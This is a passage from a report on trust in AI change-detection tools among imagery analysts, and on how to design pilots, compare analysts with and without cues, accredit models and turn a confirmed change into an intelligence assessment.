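Much of Lee and See's evidence comes from simulators and laboratories. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) instead asked people who had worked in US intelligence to describe in detail a real occasion when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system, a method called the critical incident technique. The sample contained 30 incidents from 29 people, and Dorton (2022) analysed it again in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

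The most prominent factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand what it was doing. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so it is hard to tell what caused the change in trust.

An early article on the same research, Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* (2021), gives counts for nine stories from naval intelligence:

| Factor | Present when trust rose (4 stories) | Present when trust fell (5 stories) |
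|---|---|---|
| Whether people understood the system | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |

Nine stories are too few to rank the factors, and people remember dramatic failures better than months of routine success, so the details of the stories are more informative than a ranking. Search and rescue planners could not find the errors in a geospatial product because they did not understand the theory behind it. A signals intelligence collector knew that the system was good at noticing signals but poor at classifying them, and was happy to use it as a "tipper", a source of hints about where to look.

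Users could also trust a system that was often wrong. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, used these interviews, eight new ones and 30 published incidents to write questions for developers. They quote one person who gained confidence because the algorithm "consistently gives results that are imperfect". This fits experiments that Lee and See describe, in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. So analysts may find it easier to work with a change detector that fails on every snowy image than with one that fails occasionally for no visible reason.

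Another user valued a tool with poor precision because it found things in a mass of data that nobody could have read. That person had nothing to lose by trying it, much like an analyst searching an area that nobody would otherwise examine. Users of a geospatial tool, however, lost trust in it even though they believed its red, yellow and green map was correct, because they didn't know what to do when it showed red.

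### How other people change a user's trust

Dorton found 27 cases in which a user's trust changed because of what other people did with the system. He calls this "supradyadic" trust, meaning it involves more than the user and the machine.

Seventeen of the cases concerned events before the user had used the system. In ten of these, trust depended on whether end users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in the other seven it depended on who had prepared the system's data. One participant lost trust because inexperienced staff had labelled the training examples and had to give an answer even when unsure.

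Seven cases arose during use. In four, people outside the system confirmed or contradicted its output, as when a second intelligence team confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. In two, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the AI and could no longer spot its errors. In the last, a user trusted the system more because they could shout across the hallway to get it fixed.

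The remaining three cases arose afterwards. In one, less experienced users had passed quick AI estimates to their superiors as facts. The specialists took a month or longer to work out the real answer, then had to tell those users that they had given their superiors wrong numbers. The specialists still knew what the tool was good for but had lost trust in how others used it.

Dorton doubts whether all of this is about trust in AI. Bad labels make a model worse, so a user who hears about them may just be learning about its performance. This is a good objection, but the practical lesson still holds that analysts treat what they know about a system's makers and other users as evidence. They may be wrong to do so. A colleague's praise is weak evidence if she works on desert airfields and the listener works on ports, and when everyone on a team repeats one person's bad experience, it is still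 only one observation.

To learn how trust and distrust spread among teammates, Duan, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI (*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, 2025). *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly and recommends more studies of people in their normal work.

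### From the first cue to routine use

An early mistake can do lasting damage to trust in a system. Lee and See report that when a system started out unreliable and then improved, people trusted and used it less than the improvement warranted. Trust stayed higher when a system started out reliable and then got worse. People who expected perfection were also inclined to give up on automation once they saw it fail.

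However, an analyst's first few cues are a poor sample. At the agency that compares 20,000 image pairs a day, 8 percent of cues are real at the lower alert threshold. Even if the system is working as intended, the chance that her first ten cues are all false is 0.92^10, or 43 percent. At the higher threshold, where 41 percent of cues are real, that chance is only about half a percent, and ten false cues in a row would be a good reason to call the developers. She can't tell whether ten false cues are normal or a sign of a fault unless somebody has told her what precision to expect.

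After a fault, trust changes gradually. Lee and See describe experiments in simulated process plants in which trust followed a first-order differential equation, meaning that it moved quickly at first and then more slowly. The simplest equation of this kind has the solution:

T(t) = C + (T₀ − C)e^(−t/τ)

T₀ is a person's trust at the start, C is the level of trust that the system's current performance would eventually produce, t is the elapsed time, and τ is the time constant, which is larger for people who adjust slowly. Suppose an analyst's trust has fallen to 3 out of 10, and the developers then fix the software so that her trust would eventually rise to 7. If τ is ten shifts, her trust reaches 5.5 after ten shifts and 6.8 after 30. An agency that surveyed her in the week of the repair would conclude that the repair had failed.

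The calculation assumes that she keeps seeing how the system performs. If she stops opening its cues, her trust may stay at 3 indefinitely. Lee and See point out that this problem is worse for some machines than for others. An operator who takes manual control of a pump can't see how the automatic controller would have done, but people can watch a target-cueing system's output without relying on it. An agency can therefore show an analyst, after she has finished her own search, which of her finds the software had also flagged.

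People interviewed for Dorton and Harper's research and for ELATE responded in several ways when they lost trust in a system. One team began checking every line of data before running its system, which took a great deal of work. In another team, reviewers routinely asked analysts to change one input with a predictable effect, to test that the system was working. A signals intelligence team kept using its AI to detect things but stopped using it to identify them. One person stopped using a document search tool because it returned too many irrelevant results.

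Trust could also recover without any improvement in accuracy. One group thought its detection system was broken because it gave no output until it detected something. The group used the system extensively once they trusted the indicators that it was running properly. An empty cue queue could likewise mean that nothing has changed or that the software isn't working, so the software should report how many image pairs it has compared and how many it could not use because of cloud.

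Drone pilots said they would want to reset their level of trust after a software update, whereas an intelligence user assumed, without evidence, that the developers had fixed earlier failures. The pilots' approach is safer because new training data can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

Routine use brings the opposite risk, because people may check a trusted system less often and so notice fewer of its faults. General attitudes towards automation are a poor guide to who will do this. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than those who scored low (53 percent against 19 percent).

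| Stage | What researchers have observed | What is inferred for imagery analysts |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Intelligence staff trusted a tool because their new team already used it | That a colleague's word outweighs an official briefing |
| Early visible error | In experiments, trust stayed low after an unreliable start | That a few false change cues have the same effect |
| Repair or abandonment | Intelligence staff recalled adding checks, narrowing a tool's role or giving it up | How common each response is |
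| Routine use | In experiments, people monitored trusted automation less; intelligence staff described colleagues who could not spot errors | How quickly this happens with change cues |

The sequence is also partly an inference, because Dorton and Harper asked people to recall particular incidents and did not follow a group of analysts over time from their first use of a system.

### Why analysts hold back

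False alarms and unexplained output are the best-supported causes of reluctance. Errors or false alarms appeared in three of the five naval stories about losing trust, and *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)* (2022) also found that perceived errors and false alarms were the most common themes influencing trust. But all five stories also involved a lack of understanding, so the interviews can't show whether users who saw errors would have tolerated them if they had known the reason for them.

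Personal accountability is harder to measure, but one of Dorton and Harper's naval stories shows why it could matter. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat that could not have been there. The sailor did not know that the software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The officer in charge nearly sent the ship to battle stations. He then lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their section, and they needed almost half the deployment to regain it. The sailor also became afraid to make firm calls.

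The designers presumably chose that setting because a missed threat is so dangerous, but the sailor suffered the consequences of the false alarm. An analyst who has seen this happen may reasonably decline to put her name to a machine's finding, even if she thinks it is probably right. Lee and See describe an experiment consistent with this. People's decisions to hand over control depended on how they thought others saw them when the partner was supposedly human, but not when it was a machine. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they alone answer for a machine.

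In *Human-On-The-Loop*, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, from NGA and the research organisation MITRE, ask who would be to blame if a ship sank because an automatically updated chart contained an unknown bias, and leave the question open. They know the agency, but their article is an argument and gives no data on how often such worries stop analysts from using a tool.

Fear of losing the valued part of the job has the weakest support. Arthur and colleagues warn that experienced staff may leave if they think the organisation no longer values their contribution, and Kalweit expected friction if machines began to interpret activity. Dorton and Harper listed worry about being replaced as a possible factor, but their naval article reports no story in which it played a part. The absence of such stories is not strong evidence against it, because people may be unwilling to give it as a reason. Some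 interviewees worried about losing skills, but mainly because nobody could then take over when the machine failed.

An agency could tell these causes apart by watching what analysts do. If false cues are the problem, analysts will probably open more cues when precision improves. If they fear blame, they may open cues readily but leave them out of their reports, and cite them more willingly when a supervisor shares the responsibility. If they fear for their role, they will probably accept help with finding changes but resist software that explains what the changes mean, however accurate it is.

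### When reluctance is justified

Analysts are sometimes reluctant to rely on a system because it is weak. One all-source analyst, who combined several kinds of intelligence, expected a new tool to be useful until they learned that its makers had built it on bad assumptions and saw the answers it gave. In another case, a forecasting system performed well when it had enough data, but real operations could never supply that much, and the programme ended. Teaching these users to trust the systems more would have made their work worse.

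A system can be useful even when most of its cues are false. At the agency with 20,000 image pairs a day, reviewing the cues is still far quicker than searching by hand, even though most are false, so ignoring them would be a mistake. But an analyst would be right to distrust the absence of a cue at a familiar site where she usually finds more changes than the software does.

If an analyst is reluctant to use a system, managers should ask her for examples of its errors before they send her on a course. If her examples all come from one season or one type of site, the system may have a fault that doesn't show up in its average score.

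### Explanations, scores, training and a part in the design

Explanations raised trust in some of the interviews. One text-sorting system showed users the words and phrases behind its decisions, which reassured them that those decisions were based on the right things. But nobody measured whether users then caught more of its errors. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They cite studies in which more realistic images increased people's reliance on target cues and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. Atf and Lewis also see a tension between explanation and trust, since an explanation encourages people to examine a decision critically.

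The most useful explanation of a change cue is probably one the analyst can check. The software could show both images, their dates and viewing angles, and why it ruled out shadow. Analysts also need access to the unmarked images. When one organisation removed the raw data from a display, users protested that they could no longer see faint signals the computer had missed, and the developers put the data back.

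Analysts learn little from a confidence score alone about how a system reached its conclusion. Dorton and Harper remark that a commander who asked an analyst how she reached a conclusion would hardly accept ".79" as an answer. Scores can still help people decide how much weight to give a source. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people gave more weight to reliable sources when the display used brightness to show reliability.

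Lee and See recommend showing how past performance has depended on the situation. At the airfield, the cue might come with a note that 24 of 60 similar cues were real in summer and two of ten in snow. Giving the counts instead of just "20 percent" shows how uncertain the snow figure is, since two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

Training has some experimental support, mostly from aviation. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after training on the situations in which the aids were reliable. Pilots who knew that a prediction display was imperfect divided their attention better between it and the raw data. In a flight simulation, people detected later automation failures substantially better after they took back a monitoring task for ten minutes. An agency could similarly give analysts regular sessions without cues,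 which would also show whether the analysts' own skills were declining.

Involving analysts in labelling and design could improve both the system and their trust in it. Analysts know which changes matter, and those who label images learn which cases are ambiguous. The labelling software should let them record that they are unsure, or their guesses will enter the training data as if they were certain. Dorton's ten cases show that users care about such involvement, but not that it makes their trust more accurate. People who helped to build a system may be too forgiving of it. An agency could test this by giving the same set of cues, some of them wrong, to analysts who took part in the design and analysts who did not, and comparing how many errors each group catches.

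## Running a pilot and deciding whether to field the system

A pilot is a trial of the change detector on real work, limited in place and time. It can show whether analysts would do better without the detector, which they can't judge from a handful of examples, even if those who distrust it can name its faults. The pilot should end in a decision to field the system or drop it.

Suppose an agency is considering the imaginary airfield system. Each month the system compares 1,000 pairs of images, about 20 of which contain a relevant change. It sends 65 cues, 16 of which point to real changes.

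### A narrow question and a manual baseline

A pilot should ask a question narrow enough that the answer could be no, such as whether cues about new earthworks at 200 airfields would let analysts find about as many of them as they do now in half the time. Whether software can help imagery analysts is too broad a question, because somebody will always find some use for it. Pierson thinks Maven succeeded partly because its scope was tight, since it automated one valuable function within existing work and left the rest of imagery analysis unchanged.

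If the agency can include only 40 of the 200 airfields, managers will be tempted to pick places with clear skies and good images. Suppose the software finds 90 percent of changes at the 120 dry airfields but only 50 percent at the 80 snowy ones. A pilot at dry sites would show a hit rate of 90 percent, although the rate over all 200 is 74 percent if changes are equally common everywhere. Drawing 24 dry sites and 16 snowy ones by lot avoids this bias and gives a separate hit rate for each group.

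Next the agency measures what its analysts find without the system and how long they take. It can measure what they miss with the same planted changes and second checks it uses to measure what the software misses. Without this baseline, managers will compare the software with perfect performance. Pierson complains that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than they hold people. Analysts who know they are being timed may search more carefully than usual, so part of the baseline should come from work they did before the agency announced the pilot.

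A poor baseline can exaggerate a system's benefits. Whitworth said that a targeting cell of 20 people at Fort Bragg, using Maven, had matched and even exceeded the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in Operation Iraqi Freedom. But the two cells were about two decades apart, and networks, computers and sensors improved over that time. A fairer comparison would have been with 20 people doing the same exercise without Maven.

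### Shadow use

In shadow use, the software runs alongside the existing workflow without affecting any reports. Its cues go to a separate reviewer rather than to the analysts, so a false cue takes up only the reviewer's time. The agency learns how many cues arrive each day, how late they are, how often the software fails to process an image, and what share of the cues are real.

The analysts' reports may omit real changes, so scoring the software against them alone can make it look less precise than it is. Suppose the analysts find 15 of the month's 20 real changes, and the software flags 12 of those plus four that they missed. Scored against the reports, the four extra finds count as false alarms, and precision appears to be 18 percent instead of 25. The one change that both missed is in neither the reports nor the software's flags. To find such changes, the reviewer has to search the uncued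 pairs as well. That takes about 230 hours for three months of this small system, and for a larger one the agency would have to search only a sample.

After three months the agency has found about 60 real changes, and the software has flagged 48 of them. The measured hit rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 88 percent. After one month, with 16 of 20 flagged, the range would be 58 to 92 percent. A three-month summer pilot also doesn't show how well the software works when there is snow on the ground.

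A vendor who can see the pilot's sites and results can adjust the model to fit them, and the score will then overstate how well the model performs elsewhere. To prevent this, the agency can take delivery of a fixed version before it reveals the sites, and restart the scoring if the vendor changes anything. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a similar public scheme. NIST, the US standards institute, tests models that developers submit voluntarily, using blind data in a closed environment, which reduces the risk that the developers have already trained on the test material. The first three tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so an intelligence agency would have to build its own version from its archive.

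Shadow use can't show how analysts will behave when they see the cues, because they never do.

### The same images with and without cues

The agency can find that out by giving the stored images to analysts who have not seen them. Each analyst searches half of the images with cues and the other half without, and a second analyst does the reverse. Every change then gets one search with cues and one without, so neither method has the easier images or the better analysts. Half of the analysts should start with cues and half without them, because people improve with practice.

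The analysts with cues should work as the agency intends them to work later. Here that means opening only the cued pairs. Suppose the 60 changes turn out like this:

| | Found without cues | Missed without cues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with cues | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Missed with cues | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 60 |

Analysts found 46 changes with cues and 44 without, a difference of 3 percentage points in favour of the cues. Only the 20 changes that one method found and the other missed carry any information about which is better. If b is the number found only with cues, c the number found only without them, and n the total, the standard error of the difference is:

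√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √[11 + 9 − 4/60] / 60 ≈ 0.074

Twice that is about 15 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points worse with cues to 18 points better. A manager who reads "no significant difference" as "just as good" would overlook a possible loss of one change in nine. With 240 changes in the same proportions, the range would shrink to between 4 points worse and 11 points better.

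The nine changes that people found only without cues are worth examining closely, because the agency would miss them if it relied on the software. If seven of them are under snow, the remedy is obvious, but they are harder to work around if they have nothing in common.

Volunteers are a common source of bias in a pilot because they tend to be more curious about the software and more patient with it than the colleagues who will have to use it later. The agency should instead select participants at random from the whole team. It should include more than two or three people, since one careless analyst in a group that small could account for most of the misses. Participants will probably still check cues more carefully than they would in routine work, because they know their answers will be scored.

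### Live use at some of the sites

In limited live use, analysts act on the cues in real reports at 20 of the 40 airfields, again chosen at random, while work at the other 20 goes on as before. The agency can now see for the first time whether analysts open the cues when they are busy, and whether they spend the hours saved on other work or use them up checking cues.

Results from live use tend to make a system look better than it is because its developers are close by, fixing faults within the hour and answering questions that users will later have to look up in a manual. Misses are also harder to count than in any earlier stage because nobody searches the uncued images at the cued sites, so the random checks have to continue.

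The agency should let analysts switch the system off, and log when and why they do. Via Satellite (2024) describes a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, the software that shows soldiers Maven's output. Some soldiers were sceptical at first about using AI for artillery, but lost that scepticism with experience. Later, operators disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy getting worse, which the study called "justified skepticism". An agency should want this behaviour, but it works only for faults that operators can see, and they have little to alert them when an algorithm starts to miss things.

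### Criteria written before the results

The agency should write down what would count as success before it sees any results. For the airfield pilot the criteria and results might be:

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| With cues, analysts find at most 10 points fewer changes, allowing for chance | 3 points more, but possibly 11 fewer | No |
| Analysts' hours fall by at least half | From 83 a month to 14, including checks of 100 uncued pairs | Yes |
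| The software flags at least 60 percent of changes at snowy sites | 9 of 18 | No |

Managers who first see this table after the pilot will be inclined to treat 11 as close enough to 10, especially when they stand to gain 69 hours a month. If they have agreed before the pilot to decide on each climate separately, they can return the snow model to the vendor and collect more cases from the dry airfields, where the software flagged 39 of 42 changes.

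Defence departments have often skipped this step. In the US Department of Defense's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations, military users tried out prototypes in realistic settings before the department decided whether to buy more. *Defense Acquisitions* (2002), a review of 24 of the 99 demonstrations by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that the department lacked specific criteria for judging the results and might therefore be buying on too little knowledge.

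In 21 of the 24 projects, at least some of the technology reached users. The services bought more of it in 13 cases and kept using the test equipment in eight. Without consistent criteria for success, these figures mostly reflect demand from the services. GAO also found that services sometimes declined to pay for technology that had proved itself, because they had other priorities. Whether an agency fields a system is therefore weak evidence of how well it works. A demonstration can still be selective. One project tested 128 items for fighting in cities, including ladders and knee pads, and judged 32 worth keeping for further evaluation.

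### RADIUS and SAIP

In the 1990s, US agencies were trying to bring change detection to imagery analysts. RADIUS (Research and Development for Image Understanding Systems) built three-dimensional models of sites so that software could compare new images with them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency paid five institutions to work on building the models and detecting change. One of them, the University of Maryland, combined the models with analysts' knowledge of what to look for.

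The developers of the RADIUS testbed found that much of the difficulty was in the interface. Someone had to choose an algorithm and its settings, and the screen had to show both the change and the earlier results. Unless the software hid most of this complexity, training analysts would cost too much. These lessons are useful for designing a workstation, but they don't show whether analysts found more changes with it.

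*An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) describes Semi-Automated IMINT (imagery intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. Its developers designed it for the radar on the Global Hawk drone, which they expected to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of North Korea. The main targets were Scud missile launchers. Because launchers move, a report had to go out within five minutes of the radar imaging one, but existing systems took five to 15 minutes. The designers allowed two minutes for processing and two for an analyst. A new image arrived about every minute, so two analysts could keep up.

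The software first marked every bright object, then discarded false alarms with several filters, including a comparison with objects detected earlier. In the worst terrain the designers planned for, wooded country around towns, they assumed 110 false alarms per square kilometre before filtering and hoped to cut the number by a factor of up to 100. The radar covered 138 square kilometres a minute, so even with the full reduction, each minute of imagery would contain about 150 false alarms, and the analyst would have two minutes to review it. The system ranked the candidates and tried to identify them so that she could start with the most likely ones. False alarm rates also varied enormously from place to place, so a demonstration over open desert would have been a poor guide to the system's performance in wooded country.

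Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, wrote that two analysts and a supervisor could use the system to produce target reports within five minutes of receiving the data. This claim by the developers about speed doesn't establish how many launchers the analysts would have found or how many reports would have been wrong. Around the same time, the Air Force experiment by See and colleagues found that cue boxes on radar images made volunteers more confident but no more accurate overall. SAIP was one of the department's technology demonstrations, but not among the 24 that GAO reviewed.

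### Trials of commercial analytics

NGA has since tried a good deal of commercial software. In *Commercial SAR Change Detection*, Valdez presented an NGA research project that used commercial radar satellites for change cues. Two of its aims are good reasons for a pilot: to watch areas that other, heavily tasked systems did not routinely cover, and to produce unclassified cues, which NGA could share faster and more widely.

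According to Whitworth, NGA had made 53 "bailments" since 2018, agreements that let it test a company's product free of charge. More than a dozen, or roughly one in four, had led to a contract or a research agreement. This suggests that NGA turns some products down, or at least doesn't pursue them. The other trials didn't necessarily fail, because some may still have been running in May 2025 and others may have ended for lack of money.

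Contracts are even weaker evidence of performance. Thirteen companies supply NGA with commercial GEOINT data and services under Luno B, a $200 million contract. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported a separate $5.3 million award for AI change detection to Vantor, the satellite company formerly called Maxar Intelligence. Company representatives said its program can detect disturbed ground and changes to buildings, roads and vegetation. None of this information includes a hit rate or a false alarm rate, so a buyer at another agency should ask for both.

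Allied countries are also paying for development. AAP's *SkyFi Selected for NATO DIANA 2026 Defense Innovation Accelerator*, a company announcement, describes a NATO scheme that gives selected firms funding and access to more than 200 test centres from January 2026. SkyFi will use the support to develop a platform that analyses several kinds of data for decisions in crises. NATO selected the proposal because it seemed promising, before any of the testing. The British work on radar coherence and the German work on drone video were also research projects, not field programmes.

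### Maven, from drone video to 20,000 users

Project Maven, the largest programme of this kind, began in 2017 with a narrow problem: drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. The Pentagon set up a team to have software mark vehicles and other objects in the video. Pierson describes how engineers, operators and managers then improved the models on live mission data. NGA took over the GEOINT parts in January 2023.

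Whitworth said that by May 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, working through more than 35 military tools. The number of users had more than quadrupled since March 2024. He also said that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 percent in a year, and that in one exercise a unit had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.

These figures measure spread and speed. Rapid growth is some evidence that the tool is useful, because soldiers who have a choice would probably not keep using a worthless one, but people also use software because their commander or new unit does. The Army's figure of 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour is a goal, not a result. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to discover that a detection is wrong.

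Maven also mainly recognises objects. NGA's ASPEN programme is closer to change detection, since it monitors behaviour around the world and is meant to warn analysts when that behaviour changes. NGA describes it as a five-year modernisation that began in May 2023, so it is due to finish around 2028. NGA's description covers ASPEN's goals but includes no measured results.

### What NGA's accreditation covers

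In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its model. This matters because a score from a careless test is unreliable. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that the pilot covers generative AI as well as computer vision. Whitworth told reporters that the United States could end up apologising for a mistaken identification.

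By May 2025, NGA had drawn up criteria for a model card, a standard document describing a model, and had accredited two models. Maven uses one of them, and another US intelligence organisation developed the other. Accrediting two models in about nine months is a slow start, although Whitworth promised to make the process quick.

NGA opened a larger campaign to industry in 2026. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives the closing date as 21 July, and SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process that could give successful companies an advantage in winning government contracts. That possible advantage gives companies a strong incentive to take part and to prepare for the examination. A count of the models that passed would be of little use without the number that failed and the reasons they failed.

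A separate course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), trains people. NGA held the first classes in April and May 2024 for software developers and users. The course covers problems specific to each group, and NGA wants users to learn to assess the risks of applying AI to GEOINT. The certification also asks participants to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, but a pledge is unlikely to help an analyst notice a change the system didn't mark. In the Sandia experiments, even people who were directly warned about model errors missed most of the targets that the model had missed. Practice on the system's actual mistakes would probably help analysts more than a pledge or a warning.

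### Accreditation at a particular site

If NGA has accredited a change detector, an analyst has good reason to believe that its developers tested it competently, but she still doesn't know how it performs on her port in February. Even if its hit rate and false alarm rate were the same everywhere, the share of its cues that reflect real changes would still depend on how often such changes occur at each site. The right alert threshold therefore differs between a busy port and an empty desert, even though the same accreditation covers both.

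The same limit applies in medicine. In *Radiology AI Accreditation Targets Real-World Safety Gaps*, Yesil (2026) points out that US Food and Drug Administration approval does not guarantee that a tool will be accurate in a local hospital three years later, because software drifts and staff misuse alerts. A new American scheme therefore accredits the facility that uses the AI. An intelligence agency could similarly require each unit to show that it has tested the model on its own sites, has put someone in charge of the threshold, and still checks a sample of uncued images.

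Sites where nobody knows the true changes are the hardest to cover in a pilot. In *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, Ralph, Eaton and colleagues worked on predicting how well a target detector would do in such areas. Such a prediction could help an agency decide where to test first, but the agency would need to confirm it with local tests.

### Updating an accredited model

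Accreditation becomes harder to interpret when developers retrain the model. If updates never need a new approval, the original one soon refers to a version no longer in use. But requiring approval for every update will leave the model behind whatever the adversary is doing, which is Pierson's main complaint about procurement.

Comparing the old and new versions on stored images can settle most cases. Suppose the agency keeps 200 pairs with known changes, and the old version flags 160 of them. The new one flags 168, because it catches 18 changes that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught. If eight of those ten are vehicles under trees, the new version is worse for an analyst who covers a wooded garrison, and she needs to know that before she opens her queue. The agency could run the new version in shadow for a few weeks while the old one keeps sending cues, and then switch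 site by site.

Pierson wants agencies to approve retraining, updating and performance monitoring when they approve the original purchase. This would fit reasonably well with AGAIM, which already examines how developers build and test models. The approval could specify the stored test set and the largest allowed drop in performance at detecting any type of change. A new version within those limits would not need another examination. The test set would need regular additions, because otherwise developers would gradually tune the model to it.

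### Whether machines should search first

Pierson argues more broadly that agencies have run enough pilots. She considers change detection and object tracking mature, and blames institutions for keeping them out of daily work. Agencies reward analysts for their own judgement rather than for supervising software, so analysts wonder what they will be worth if software examines the imagery first. No single official is responsible for the result. She wants every project to have an operational sponsor, criteria for moving into service and an end date, after which the agency must "transition or terminate" it. Software would do the first search by default, and analysts would have to justify scanning by hand.

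Pierson supports this by comparing the United States with China and Israel. She argues that China gains from using automated monitoring widely, even where individual systems are less sophisticated than American ones. Israel built automation into its operations because it had too few analysts for the volume of data. Both cases show that a military can organise itself around machine cues, but not how many changes the machines miss. Pierson also acknowledges that Israel's use has caused controversy over accountability and civilian harm.

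Her evidence that the technology is mature is weaker. Maven is her best example, but she writes that object detection alone can't support the full range of intelligence missions. She also points to computer vision in farming and logistics, but notes elsewhere that commercial users can accept errors that intelligence work can't. She gives no hit rates or false alarm rates for change detection. Results such as those from the BRIGHT Challenge count against her claim. The leading team's score there fell by more than 80 percent on disasters that were new to its software. "Mature" may fairly describe a detector for new buildings in familiar places, but not one for hidden launchers in unfamiliar places.

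NGA's present leaders are more cautious in what they promise. Brett Markham, the deputy director, said in May 2026 that some people believe the agency can already know everything all the time, but "I wish that were true." SpaceNews also notes that algorithms are limited in how well they interpret context. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp says that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that people will stay involved in the most important decisions. But she also wants NGA to become an "AI first organization", and its new Rapid Capabilities Office will take more risk in buying technology. Pierson also wants people to keep the final judgment. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether people or machines should examine the imagery, and how much proof an agency needs before people stop examining it.

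Pierson is right that a pilot needs criteria and an end date, and GAO's findings support her. Without them, a pilot can run for years without anyone learning anything from it. But a fixed end date causes trouble when the event of interest is rare. If launchers leave a garrison only twice during the pilot and the software catches both departures, its true hit rate could still be as low as 22 percent, since software with that rate would catch both about 5 percent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). The agency's decision to field or cancel the system would then depend on luck. The agency should also count planted changes, or limit its decision to the common changes.

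Whether machine-first detection should be the default depends on whether anyone would search the area otherwise. If nobody would, delay means missing changes that the software would have flagged, 16 a month in the airfield example. If analysts already search the area well, the agency should wait until it has compared the two methods on the same images, although in the meantime routine searching will take up hours that analysts could spend on other work.

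The decision to field the system may also be hard to reverse. At a workforce panel at the same symposium, reported by SpaceWatch.Global, John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked how anyone would become a senior analyst if AI removed the junior jobs. Imagery analysts learn what a normal airfield looks like partly by searching hundreds of images in which nothing has happened. If an agency stops manual searching and later discovers that its software has been missing something, it will need analysts who can still search without the software.

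## From a cue to an intelligence report

An analyst who confirms a cue has established that a place looks different from before. Her readers want to know what is there and what it means. Answering those questions takes more evidence than two images that differ.

Suppose the software flags a hilltop where bare soil has replaced trees, 40 kilometres from a border. The analyst opens the two original images instead of relying on the change mask. She checks that both show the same hilltop, that the dates are right, and that no cloud or processing fault in the baseline caused the difference. Older images show forest in March, a new road in April and six flat pads in a ring by June.

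She then lists innocent causes and looks for signs of each. A wind farm would have single foundations a few hundred metres apart, and a quarry would get deeper. A ring of pads fits neither, but it could be the start of a fuel depot. She puts the chance of a missile site at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4.

### Seeking a second source

A second sensor helps only if its image would look different under the competing explanations. Suppose a radar image shows long metal objects on four of the pads, a pattern eight times as common at missile sites as at the alternatives:

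new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 8 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 equal a probability of 67 percent. A radar image that showed only the clearing would have left the odds at 1 to 4, because every explanation includes a clearing.

The sources also have to be independent. If a colleague's report mentions launchers on the hilltop but relies on the same radar image, it adds nothing. An analyst who counted it as new evidence would multiply the odds by eight again and reach 94 percent.

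If she still can't decide, she orders a new image and specifies what it needs to show. A sharper image might show whether the objects have wheels. If the image were taken when the sun was low, the objects would cast shadows long enough to measure their height. She then records the result where other analysts will find it, even if it is inconclusive.

| Statement | Evidence needed | How it could be wrong |
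|---|---|---|
| Something changed | Two aligned images that differ | Bad baseline, shadow, processing fault |
| Someone built six pads in a ring | A close reading of the original images | Images too coarse to show the pads' shape |
| This is a missile site | Launchers, or a layout that civilian sites lack | A fuel depot or a set of decoys looks similar |
| The owner is preparing an attack | Other sources, such as intercepted orders | The site is for defence, training or bluff |

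An overhead image alone cannot establish the last statement, because the same launchers in the same places could be protecting a nearby base or covering an advance.

### When one detection tasks another satellite

Software can order the follow-up image itself. Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, describe a system that does this without a person in the loop. Their "tip" is a cue in the sense used so far, and their "cue" is an order for a new image. The system works in six steps:

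1. It receives a cue from outside data, such as ships' radio position reports, or generates one by comparing an image with the site's history. Each cue has a place, a time and a priority score.
2. It turns the cue into an imaging order that specifies the area, the type of sensor and how quickly the image will lose its value.
3. It decides which orders to fill, and when.
4. It sends those orders to the satellite operators.
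5. AI models detect objects in the new image and describe the scene in words.
6. It writes a report and, if the new image differs enough from the site's history, issues another cue.

The third step involves a trade-off because a satellite needs time to turn from one target to the next. The shortest gap between two images is the time to take one plus the time to turn. If an image takes one second and the satellite turns two degrees a second, it can image targets ten degrees apart every six seconds. An 80-second pass then has room for about 13 images, and turning to one distant target can mean missing two or three closer ones.

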